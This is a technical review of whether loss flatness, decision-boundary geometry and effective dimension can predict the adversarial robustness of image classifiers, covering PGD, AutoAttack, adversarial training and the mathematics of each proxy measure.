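# Flatness, boundary geometry and effective dimension as measures of adversarial robustness

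## Adversarial robustness and the use of proxy measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it by attacking the model and counting how often it still answers correctly. They have also looked for proxy measures, which are quantities computed from the model that could estimate its robustness without an attack. Three prominent ones are the flatness of the model's loss around its weights, the geometry of its decision boundary around the data, and the number of directions in weight space that the data determine (the effective dimension). Nearly all the evidence on them comes from image classifiers, much of it from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

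### Classifiers, loss and curvature

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, computes a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through a long chain of simple operations. Its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, determine what each operation does. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The loss measures how wrong the model's output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and about 3 when it is 5%. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a set of training examples. A separate test set then shows how well the model performs on examples it was not trained on.

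The loss depends on both the weights and the input. Its gradient is the list of its slopes, one per variable, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss, while most attacks use the gradient with respect to the input to raise it.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the slope of the loss changes from place to place. Its eigenvalues give the amount of bending along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. For example, the toy loss 50a² + 0.01b², with weights a and b, has its minimum at zero, and the eigenvalues of its Hessian are 100 and 0.02. Moving a by 0.1 from there raises the loss by 0.5, while moving b by the same amount raises it by 0.0001, so the loss is sharp in one direction and almost flat in the other. Two of the three proxies summarise these eigenvalues for a real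 network.

### Adversarial examples

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more per class, and the decision boundary is where regions of different classes meet. An adversarial example is an input deliberately moved across this boundary by a change small enough that a person would still give the original answer. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) observe in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the geometry involved, that random noise has to be very strong to fool a typical network, yet a tiny, well-chosen change can fool it on virtually any correctly classified image. So the boundary must lie far from the image in most directions and very close in a few.

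A "small" change to an image has two common definitions. One limits the change's L2 size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The other limits its L-infinity size, which is the largest change to any single value. The standard CIFAR-10 test uses an L-infinity bound of 8/255, which lets an attacker shift every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The usual L2 bound is 0.5, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. A robustness figure means little without its bound, because the two bounds allow quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 makes a change of L2 size 1.74, more than three times the L2 bound. The L2 bound lets an attacker change one value by 0.5, which the L-infinity bound forbids.

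### Attacks

The most widely used attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the original image or at a random point nearby, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and takes a step uphill. If the step leaves the permitted set, the attack moves the image back to the nearest permitted point, and the cycle repeats:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla_x L\right)$$

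Here η is the step size and P is the move back inside the bound. Under an L-infinity bound, the attack uses only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is in effect the strongest attack that uses only local gradient information.

In practice, PGD can fail badly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced the failures to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives its answer a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant does not change its decisions, but on one CIFAR-10 model it restored the gradient and exposed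 the weakness.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third looks for the shortest route across the decision boundary, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. One CIFAR-10 model classified 79.67% of test images correctly under the cross-entropy version of PGD, but only 40.22% under the full set. AutoAttack was also run on 49 published models. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten percentage points.

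Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. In 2026, the top model for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 bound has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues published it in 2024 and trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. An ordinary network on the same list scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack.

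Submissions to this test have slowed, and progress may have too. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models in the category, none newer than 2024, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. On unaltered images, their accuracy averaged 7.59 points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Almost every model near the top of that list descends from adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues put in its standard form. The model trains on adversarial examples made afresh at each step:

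$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x',w),\,y)\right]$$

The inner part finds, for each training image x with label y, the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights w to reduce that worst-case loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses a few steps of PGD to approximate the solution, which takes several times more computation than ordinary training. Madry and colleagues found that a network needs more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

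Three variants of adversarial training recur in research on proxies. TRADES trains for accuracy on unaltered images and adds a penalty when the model's predictions differ between an image and its perturbed copy. MART puts extra emphasis on training images that the model currently misclassifies. Adversarial weight perturbation shifts both the images and the weights in directions that raise the loss, then trains the model to do well despite both shifts, which in effect favors a flat loss.

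Adversarial training can lead to robust overfitting, in which a model's resistance to attacks keeps improving on its training images but stalls or falls on new ones. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 models under many settings and tested them with ten-step PGD. Some models reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but none of these exceeded 65% on the test images. The robust generalization gap, which is robust error on test data minus robust error on training data, ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points across the 1,344 models.

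### What a proxy is supposed to predict

"Predicts robustness" can mean at least three things, and a measure may do well at one and badly at another.

The most direct target is robust accuracy on test data, which is what a user of the model cares about, but much of the literature targets the robust generalization gap instead. Robust test error equals robust training error plus this gap, so a small gap is good only if the training error is also small. An ordinary network that an attack defeats on every training and test image has a gap of zero. A model that resists the attack on 95% of its training images and 60% of its test images has a gap of 35 points but is far more useful. The choice of target also affects how well a measure appears to work. Across the models of Kim and colleagues, boundary thickness had almost no rank correlation with the gap but a moderate one with robust accuracy.

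The remaining target, the safe radius, is defined for a single input. It is the distance from that input to the decision boundary, so no smaller change can alter a correct answer. Robust accuracy at a given bound is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and whose safe radius exceeds the bound. This is a rather coarse summary, because two models may both score 60% at 8/255 even if the safe radii of the counted images barely exceed the bound for one model and far exceed it for the other. A guarantee for one image does not carry over to another, so a theorem about the safe radius has to hold for most of the data to imply much about robust accuracy.

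### Why not simply attack the model?

The most practical reason to use a proxy is computing time. Kim and colleagues considered using AutoAttack for their comparison, but found that it needed ten minutes per batch of images on one of their larger networks. Measuring the gap between training and test robustness also requires adversarial examples for both sets. For roughly 1,300 models, they estimated that this would take at least a year on six graphics processors. They used PGD instead and checked the substitution on 30 models from RobustBench. For all but two, the gaps under the two attacks lay almost on a straight line. Other researchers shorten the test itself. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results for three of AutoAttack's four components on a quarter of the test images, and its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

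How much computation a proxy saves, if any, depends on the measure and on the attack it replaces. Computing boundary thickness involves running PGD, which is itself an attack. A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with a hundred trillion entries, so measures based on its eigenvalues have to use estimates.

Diagnosis is arguably the better reason to use a proxy measure. An attack can show that a model fails on 40% of images, but it gives little hint of what to change. If flatness, for example, causes robustness, then a training method can aim for flatness directly, as adversarial weight perturbation does. Correlation is not enough for this, because changing a quantity that is only correlated with robustness won't make the model more robust.

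Attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack may succeed where others failed. One RobustBench entry has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a further attack suited to its design, and it ranks second because of the lower figure. Another entry's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Mathematical proof can give a lower bound. For one small network on the list, the two bounds are nearly equal, with a proven accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.64%, but that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

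Most proxies for robustness have the same problem as the attacks used to validate them. If a researcher validates a proxy against PGD results, the validation misses any adversarial examples that PGD failed to find. Only a measure with a proof that links its value to a safe radius would offer a guarantee that attacks cannot.

### Judging a proxy, and the question of combining several

Kendall's tau, which recurs in the evidence, measures how similarly two quantities rank the same set of models. A pair of models counts as agreeing if the one with the higher proxy value is also more robust. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from -1, when the two rankings are reversed, to 1, when they are identical. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.3 means that 65% of pairs agree, which is better than chance but a poor basis for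 choosing between two particular models.

R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted formula, usually a straight line, accounts for when predicting it from another. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always guessing the average. If one quantity consistently rises with the other but along a strong curve, tau can be high while the R-squared of a straight-line fit is modest. Both measures depend heavily on which models are in the sample, and neither shows causation.

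No single measure has been sufficient by such standards. Kim and colleagues reached that conclusion for the measures they tested, including flatness and boundary thickness. Khachaturov and Mullins then examined effective dimension in *Complexity Matters* (2024) and found that networks with lower values tended to be more robust, though with clear outliers. They suggested that future work might combine effective dimension, boundary geometry and flatness into a more unified and accurate predictor of robustness.

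A composite of flatness, boundary geometry and effective dimension might measure robustness better than any one of them, provided they capture different things and each carries some information about robustness. Combining them gains little if they largely measure the same thing. Boundary geometry describes the input space, where the attack takes place, but flatness and effective dimension come from the Hessian with respect to the weights, which an adversary leaves unchanged. Their connection to robustness is therefore not obvious and needs an argument.

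## How flatness, boundary geometry and effective dimension are defined and computed

Flatness, boundary geometry and effective dimension can each be measured in several ways, and two measures of the same property can rank the same networks in opposite orders. A finding about flatness therefore means little without the formula, loss and data used to compute it.

### Sharpness and the Hessian

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in the loss that a weight change of limited length can cause. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, define it, up to a constant factor, as

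$$\frac{\max_{\|\nu\|\le\epsilon} L(w+\nu) - L(w)}{1+L(w)}$$

Here w is the vector of trained weights, L the average loss over a data set, ν a change to the weights and ε its maximum length. Researchers cannot find the worst change exactly for a large network, so they search for it by gradient ascent on the loss, as PGD does with pixels, and obtain a lower bound on the largest rise. Average-case sharpness is the mean rise over random changes, which takes only one loss evaluation per draw.

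For small changes to the weights, the Hessian H determines both quantities. The slope is zero at a minimum, so a change ν raises the loss by about ½νᵀHν. The worst change of length ε points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ and raises the loss by about ½ε²λ. Random noise of variance σ² on every weight raises the loss on average by about ½σ² times the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue and the trace can differ greatly. A network with one eigenvalue of 100 and a million eigenvalues of 0.001 has a trace of 1,100, 1,000 of which comes from nearly flat directions.

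The largest eigenvalue and the trace can both be estimated without forming the full Hessian. Standard software can multiply the Hessian by any vector using a small multiple of the computation needed for one gradient. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian turns it towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The trace is estimated by averaging vᵀHv over vectors v whose entries are randomly 1 or -1, since the expected value of vᵀHv is the trace.

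### Tolerance to noise

Another approach fixes a rise in error and finds how much noise in the weights causes it. For example, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight and find the largest σ at which the average training error rises by no more than ten percentage points. Their measure is 1/σ², so higher values mean greater sharpness. It is called PAC-Bayes sharpness after a class of theorems that bound the test error of a model with random weights.

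In this measure, σ tends to shrink as networks grow, because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. A magnitude-aware version reduces this dependence on size by giving larger weights more noise. On networks of varying width, Maddox and colleagues found a correlation with test loss of -0.84 for the plain version and 0.71 for the magnitude-aware one.

Kim and colleagues' comparison includes a PAC-Bayes measure called "pacbayes_flat", which equals 1/σ, where σ is the noise that the network tolerates. Despite its name, the measure rises with sharpness, although their appendix states the opposite. Going by the formula, a positive correlation between this measure and the robust generalization gap means that sharper networks have larger gaps.

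### Flatness of the adversarial loss

All of these measures can use either the ordinary loss or the loss under attack. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, argue that flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to track robustness, and so they measure the adversarial loss. Their average-case flatness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta,\,w+\nu),\,y)\right]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta,\,w),\,y)$$

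averaged over test images x with labels y. Here ε is the bound on the image change δ, and ν is a random change to the weights. The first term is the adversarial loss after the weights move, and the second is the adversarial loss before. Subtracting the second term keeps a high loss from passing for a sharp one. As with sharpness, a low value means flat. Their worst-case flatness replaces the average over ν with a maximum.

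The weight change has a separate limit in each layer, proportional to the size of that layer's weights:

$$\|\nu^{(l)}\|_2 \le \xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2 \quad \text{for every layer } l$$

The fraction ξ can be as large as 0.5 in the average case, but in the worst case the loss rises quickly even at 0.005. This is because a random change spreads over very many directions, most of them nearly flat, while a worst-case change concentrates on the few steep ones. At 0.5 the change is up to half as long as the weights, which is far too long for the Hessian approximation to be reliable, so the average-case measure may well disagree with the trace.

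This takes a lot of computation because adversarial examples depend on the weights. For every random change to the weights, Stutz and colleagues run PGD again on the altered network, since reusing the old adversarial examples would underestimate the loss. To find the worst-case weight change, they run PGD on the weights and images together, one batch at a time. AutoAttack is unsuitable here because it stops once the model misclassifies an image and does not maximize the loss.

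### The layer-rescaling objection

Most image networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Multiplying the input to a ReLU by a positive number α therefore multiplies its output by α. As a result, multiplying all the weights of one layer by α and dividing those of the next layer by α doesn't change the network's output for any input. Dinh and colleagues showed that this rescaling can change most measures of flatness at will.

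The smallest example has two layers with one weight each. Its output is v·max(0, wx), and its only training example is the input 1 with target output 1. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(vw − 1)². Every positive pair of weights with vw = 1 fits the example perfectly and gives the same function. The second derivative is v² with respect to w and w² with respect to v, so the trace is v² + w². Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 has these effects:

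| Quantity | w = 1, v = 1 | w = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a positive input x | x | x |
| Trace, here also the largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst loss rise for a weight change of length 0.1 or less | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| PAC-Bayes 1/σ², for an average loss rise of 0.1 | about 10 | about 500 |
| Worst loss rise when each weight changes by 10% or less | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Squared weight times second derivative, for either layer | 1 | 1 |

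By the raw measures, the second network is about fifty times sharper, but no attack on its inputs could tell the two apart.

For any minimum of a ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian, there is another set of weights that computes the same function but makes the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and with it the trace, arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can enlarge many eigenvalues at once, so counting the sharp directions does not avoid the problem. Worst-case sharpness fails too, because rescaling can shrink a layer until its norm is ε, and a change of norm ε can then set the whole layer to zero, which makes the network's output constant. An older definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected low-loss region around the minimum, but this volume is infinite for every minimum with nonzero layers, so all of these minima count as infinitely flat.

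The effect is easy to produce in full-sized networks. Stutz and colleagues doubled and halved the weights of an adversarially trained network without affecting its robustness. Doubling them reduced the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian from 1,990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936. Both changes are close to the expected factor of four, since second derivatives shrink with the square of the scale.

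Because of this objection, raw sharpness cannot explain robustness on its own. It may still correlate with robustness among networks trained in similar ways, because training does not set the scale of each layer arbitrarily. Dinh and colleagues themselves acknowledge that flatter minima found by standard training tend to generalize better. Raw sharpness values are least reliable for comparing networks with different designs or training methods, because their layers may end up at different scales.

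### Measures that withstand rescaling

One fix is to limit each weight change relative to the weights. Stutz and colleagues do this for each layer, which is why the "10% or less" row of the table stays the same. Their measure is unaffected by rescaling whole layers but not by rescaling a single neuron, which changes the layer's total length and therefore how far every other neuron's weights can move. Adaptive sharpness instead ties each weight's limit to that weight's own size. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) classes it as invariant, and a 2016 definition by Keskar and colleagues as only a partial fix. The 2016 definition also lets larger weights move further, but it gives every weight a fixed extra allowance that does not shrink when the weights do. Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes is also a partial fix. In the form that Maddox and colleagues give,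 the variance of the noise is proportional to the size of the weight, but full invariance would need the standard deviation to be proportional to it.

Relative sharpness repairs the Hessian itself. For one layer with weights w, it is

$$\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_w)$$

where H_w is the part of the Hessian that belongs to that layer. Multiplying the layer by α multiplies the first factor by α² and divides the second by α², so the product stays the same.

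The measure comes from *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020), which calls it relative flatness, although low values mean flat. The paper's formula splits the Hessian into blocks for pairs of neurons and weights each block separately, so unlike the product above, it is also invariant to the rescaling of single neurons.

The squared weight norm also has a reason beyond rescaling. Petzka and colleagues treat a network as a feature extractor φ, which turns the image into a list of numbers, followed by a layer with weights w that uses those features. For any matrix A,

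$$w\,(\phi(x)+A\phi(x)) = (w+wA)\,\phi(x)$$

Changing the features, as on the left side, gives the same result as changing the weights, as on the right. If A alters the features by at most 1%, the matching weight change is at most 1% of the length of w. The resulting rise in loss depends on the curvature times the square of the length of that change, which is why the measure multiplies curvature by the squared size of the weights. For ordinary linear regression, the Hessian depends only on the data, so the measure reduces to the squared size of the weights, a standard penalty against overfitting.

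Relative sharpness covers one layer at a time, so it takes little computation. A ten-class network with 512 features before its last layer has 5,120 weights in that layer, few enough to compute their full Hessian. When a softmax follows the layer, the trace of the Hessian has a closed form.

All these repairs correct only for rescaling. Dinh and colleagues also showed that a more general change of variables, which makes each weight a nonlinear function of a new parameter, can make almost any minimum look flat or sharp. Researchers who compare flatness therefore also have to keep the network's parameterization fixed.

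### Flatness in the weights and flatness in the inputs

The loss also has a slope and a curvature with respect to the input, which differ from those with respect to the weights. Suppose a model's score is wx, with w = 0.1 and x = 10. Raising the input by 1 raises the score by only 0.1, but raising the weight by 1 raises it by 10, so the score is much flatter in the input than in the weight. Measures of flatness in the input include the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels and the local Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the output changes near a given image.

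Later papers sometimes confuse flatness in the weights with flatness in the input. Khachaturov and Mullins, for example, describe the work of Stutz and colleagues as concerning the curvature of the loss around the input data. The formula in that work measures how a weight change ν affects the loss under attack, and it contains an image change δ only because the attack alters the image. The identity of Petzka and colleagues offers one way to link the two kinds of flatness. In that identity, φ(x) can be the image itself, in which case a change to the pixels matches a change to the first layer's weights.

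Layer rescaling does not change measures in input space, because they depend only on the function the network computes. They do depend on how the input is encoded, as Dinh and colleagues point out. For example, storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every input gradient by 255. This is a smaller problem for robustness than for generalization, because the attack bound is already stated in a particular scale and the measure only has to use the same one.

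### Boundary distance and margins

For a correctly classified image, boundary distance is the same as the safe radius. Let F(x) be the score of the image's class minus the score of a rival class, so F is zero on the boundary between them. If F is linear, the distance to that boundary is |F(x)| divided by the length of F's gradient. For a neural network, this formula is only a local estimate, so researchers have to search for the boundary with an attack. Any boundary point they find gives only an upper bound on the distance.

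In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used optimization to search for the shortest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. They then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be at right angles to all earlier ones. The resulting directions are ordered roughly by distance to the boundary, nearest first. They found 50 such directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. To see what lies between these directions, they also drew 100 random directions within the space they span and located the boundary along each by bisection.

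The output margin is F(x) for the strongest rival class. It requires only one pass through the network, the least computation of any measure in the families. It measures a difference in scores, not a distance, so multiplying all the scores by ten makes it ten times larger without moving the boundary.

In classical learning theory, "margin" instead means the smallest distance from any example in a data set to the decision boundary. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, found this minimum useless for comparing networks because some images always lie almost on the boundary, which makes it close to zero for every model. They used the average distance, measured along the direction of an attack.

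### Boundary thickness

Yang and colleagues proposed boundary thickness as an alternative to the margin. It measures how gradually the model's confidence passes from one class to another. Take two inputs, x_r and x_s, which the model assigns to classes i and j, and let g be the probability of class i minus the probability of class j. Thickness is the average length of the part of the line between them on which g stays between two constants, α and β:

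$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r-x_s\|\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g(x(t)) < \beta\}\,dt\right], \qquad x(t)=t\,x_r+(1-t)\,x_s$$

The symbol **1** equals one where the condition holds and zero elsewhere, so the integral gives the share of the line where it holds. In practice, one evaluates the network at evenly spaced points along the line and counts those in the range.

A one-dimensional example shows how thickness differs from distance. Suppose a model assigns class A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), so the boundary lies at x = 0 for every k. With α = 0 and β = 0.75, the range begins at the boundary and ends where class A has a probability of 87.5%, at x = 1.95/k. An input at x = 3 has a boundary distance of 3 for every k, so an adversary needs the same change to fool any of these models. Increasing k from 1 to 10 reduces the thickness from 1.95 to 0.195 and raises the output margin from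 3 to 30. Moving the input to x = 5 raises the distance to 5 but leaves the thickness unchanged.

Thickness equals distance if α is 0, β is 1 and the line runs from the input to the nearest boundary point. With other settings, it also depends on how steeply the probabilities change, and therefore on the scale of the model's scores. This makes its link to robustness less direct than distance's. Yang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a link for linear classifiers of separable data. A thick boundary in these classifiers requires small weights, which limit how far the boundary can tilt from the position with the largest margin. For deep networks, they rely on experiments.

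The measured thickness also depends on the choice of lines. Each line starts at a random training image and ends at an adversarial example aimed at a random other class. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, the measurements used 320 images, with α set to 0 and β to 0.75, and 20 steps of PGD with an L2 bound of 1.0. That bound limited the length of each line, and therefore the measured thickness, to at most 1.0. If a line is too short to cross the whole range from α to β, the result reflects the line's length and understates the thickness. This is most likely to happen with a strongly robust model.

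### Boundary curvature

Two networks' decision boundaries may be equally far from an image but differ in shape. If the boundary near the image is flat, small changes reach it only in roughly one direction, whereas small changes in many directions reach a boundary that wraps around the image.

Geometers describe the shape of a surface at a point by its principal curvatures. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, and a flat surface has curvature zero. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier lies in a space of 3,072 dimensions and has 3,071 principal curvatures at each smooth point. For a direction u of length 1 that runs along the boundary, the curvature is

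$$\kappa(u) = -\frac{u^\top\,\nabla_x^2 F\;u}{\|\nabla_x F\|}$$

The numerator contains the second derivatives of the score difference F with respect to the input, and the denominator is the length of F's gradient. The shape operator is the matrix of these values for all directions along the boundary. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, and their average is the mean curvature. Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so curvature does not have the scale problem that thickness has.

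In the sign convention of Paiton and colleagues, curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away. The distance from the image to the nearest boundary point limits how positive the curvature there can be. If that distance is 0.5, the curvature can be at most 2, because a boundary that bent more tightly around the image would come closer somewhere else.

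The formula works poorly for ReLU networks because their scores are piecewise linear, so the boundary consists of flat facets with zero curvature that meet at creases where the curvature is undefined. Paiton and colleagues replaced ReLU with ELU, a smoother function, and found that accuracy changed little, with or without an attack. They measured curvature near 50 images, both in the full input space and within smaller sets of directions, such as the ten in which the boundary is nearest. They report that earlier methods of estimating boundary curvature had errors, so older figures may not be comparable with theirs.

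### Effective dimension

Effective dimension estimates how many directions in weight space the training data have pinned down. Statisticians used similar quantities for curve fitting from the late 1970s, and David MacKay applied the measure to neural networks in 1992. Maddox and colleagues revived it for modern networks, with the formula

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}(H,z)=\sum_{i}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}$$

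The λ values are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and z is a positive constant. An eigenvalue much larger than z adds almost 1 to the sum, one equal to z adds 0.5, and one much smaller adds almost nothing.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the weights as uncertain. Suppose the weights have variance 1/z in every direction before any data are seen. If the data add curvature λ in some direction, the variance there falls to 1/(λ + z). This is a reduction by a fraction λ/(λ + z), which is the term in the sum. The result is exact for linear models with Gaussian noise and approximate for neural networks.

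The constant z sets the curvature at which a direction starts to count. The earlier toy loss, with eigenvalues of 100 and 0.02, has an effective dimension of 1.01 when z is 1, 1.95 when z is 0.001, and 0.50 when z is 100. The scale of the loss also matters, because summing the loss over 50,000 training images instead of averaging it makes every eigenvalue 50,000 times larger. Two published values are comparable only if the researchers used the same z and the same scale.

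Maddox and colleagues tested what "pinned down" means on a small network with 2,181 weights, trained on 1,000 points in a plane. A change half as long as the weight vector, spread over the 500 flattest directions, did not change how any point was classified. A change about a hundred times shorter in the three steepest directions moved the decision boundary substantially. In a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 weights, changes that avoided the 200 steepest directions left more than 99% of training and test images in the same class. These tests used unaltered inputs, so they do not show whether the flat directions matter as little for adversarial examples.

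For large networks, the Lanczos method estimates the leading eigenvalues from repeated products of the Hessian with a vector. Maddox and colleagues ran 100 steps to get about 100 eigenvalues and argued that the rest contribute negligibly. That holds only if the sum of the remaining eigenvalues is tiny compared with z. Ten million eigenvalues, each a thousandth of z, would add about 10,000 to the true effective dimension, while an estimate from 100 positive eigenvalues can never exceed 100. The Hessian of a trained network can also have slightly negative eigenvalues, and the formula divides by nearly zero if one of them is close to −z.

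Maddox and colleagues compute the Hessian on the training data, which fits the idea that effective dimension measures what those data have determined. Khachaturov and Mullins compute it on test data. Their value still describes the curvature of the loss, but it does not have the same Bayesian meaning, because the test data were not used to set the weights.

Like raw sharpness, effective dimension can change when the weights are rescaled, even if the function stays the same. In the two-weight example, with z equal to 1, it rises from 0.67 to 0.99. Maddox and colleagues accept this and compare only networks with the same parameterization and similarly low training loss. They require low training loss because a model too small to fit its data can have a very low effective dimension and still perform badly.

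### Other meanings of "dimension"

*Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) defines a different "effective dimension" using the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to each weight. Its global version averages over all possible weight settings, while MacKay's formula describes one trained network. The 2021 measure also depends explicitly on the number of data points. With enough data and a Fisher matrix of full rank, it is on the order of the total number of weights, so it can be far larger than MacKay's for the same network design.

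The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of coordinates needed to describe how its images vary, and it does not depend on any network. Photographs of one object on a turntable have thousands of pixel values but an intrinsic dimension of about one, because only the angle changes. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates the dimension around a single point from how quickly the count of neighbouring points grows with distance. If doubling the distance multiplies the count by eight, the local dimension is three.

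The dimension of an adversarial subspace is the number of perpendicular directions in which a small change to a particular image crosses the decision boundary. It depends on the network, the image and how large a change counts as small. Paiton and colleagues stopped their search at 50 directions, so 50 is not an estimate of this dimension. A high value suggests that an attacker has many ways to succeed, but it does not directly measure how many weight directions the training data have determined.

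## Proofs linking flatness to robustness, and their limits

An attack changes the image, so a proof that flatness in the weights gives robustness has to turn a change to the image into an equivalent change to the weights. This is easy for a linear model. For deep networks, researchers have done it at either the first or the last layer, and both approaches require restrictive conditions.

### The linear case

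Suppose a model's score is w·x, the sum of each weight times its pixel value. Changing the image by δ changes the score by w·δ. A weight change ν has the same effect on this image if ν·x = w·δ, and the shortest such ν satisfies

$$\frac{\|\nu\|}{\|w\|}\le\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|}$$

A CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values are all about 0.5 has an L2 length of 28, so an attack at the usual L2 bound of 0.5 changes it by 1.8%. If no weight change of up to 1.8% noticeably raises the loss on that image, no such attack can either.

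However, the loss has to be flat for that image alone. Researchers usually measure the flatness of the average loss over many images, while an attacker picks a different change for each image. The weight change that mimics an attack on one image may lower the loss on another, so the average loss can be flat even if every image is vulnerable.

### Relative sharpness in the last layer

*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) applies the linear argument to the last layer of a deep network. Following Petzka and colleagues, it splits the network into a feature extractor φ, which contains every layer but the last, and a last layer with weights w, followed by a softmax. A relative change to the features therefore has the same effect as an equal relative change to w.

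The proofs define robustness by the loss instead of the label. A network is robust at an image if no change of length ε or less raises the loss by more than a tolerance τ. A small enough tolerance also protects the label, because a cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means the correct class has a probability above 50%.

For cross-entropy, the last layer's relative sharpness on one image has a simple closed form:

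$$S=\|w\|^2\;\|\phi(x)\|^2\;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

Here p_j is the probability that the model gives to class j. The first two factors are the sizes of the weights and of the features. The third measures the model's uncertainty and approaches zero as one class's probability approaches 1. The correct label appears nowhere in the formula, as a model with two classes illustrates:

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Uncertainty factor |
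|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.02 |

If two models match in the size of their weights and features, one that gives the wrong class 99% probability is exactly as flat as one that gives the right class 99% probability.

Multiplying all the last layer's weights by a positive constant also changes relative sharpness, although it alters only the model's confidence and none of its decisions. For a two-class image with a score difference of 2, relative sharpness is 0.21 in units of the original squared sizes of w and φ(x). Multiplying w by five reduces this to 0.0023. Dividing w by four also reduces it, to 0.029, because the squared size of the weights falls faster than the uncertainty rises. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) also notes that this measure can change substantially with confidence or scaling while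 the classifier stays the same. Unlike the layer rescaling of Dinh and colleagues, this scaling changes the scores.

Walter and colleagues focus on the last layer because, they argue, the curvature of earlier layers in a ReLU network comes from it. Away from the points where a ReLU switches on or off, every layer is linear and adds no curvature, so the second derivatives in earlier layers are those of the last layer multiplied by the weights in between. If the last layer's Hessian is zero, all the earlier ones are zero too, but a small Hessian there does not guarantee small ones earlier, because the weights can magnify it. The argument also does not cover transformers, whose attention layers add curvature.

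### From sharpness to a safe radius

If the feature extractor is Lipschitz with constant C, moving the image by ε moves the features by at most Cε. If the features also have length at least r, their relative change Δ is at most Cε/r. With C = 20, r = 10 and ε = 0.01, the features change by at most 2%, so the attack can affect the output no more than a 2% change to the last layer's weights could.

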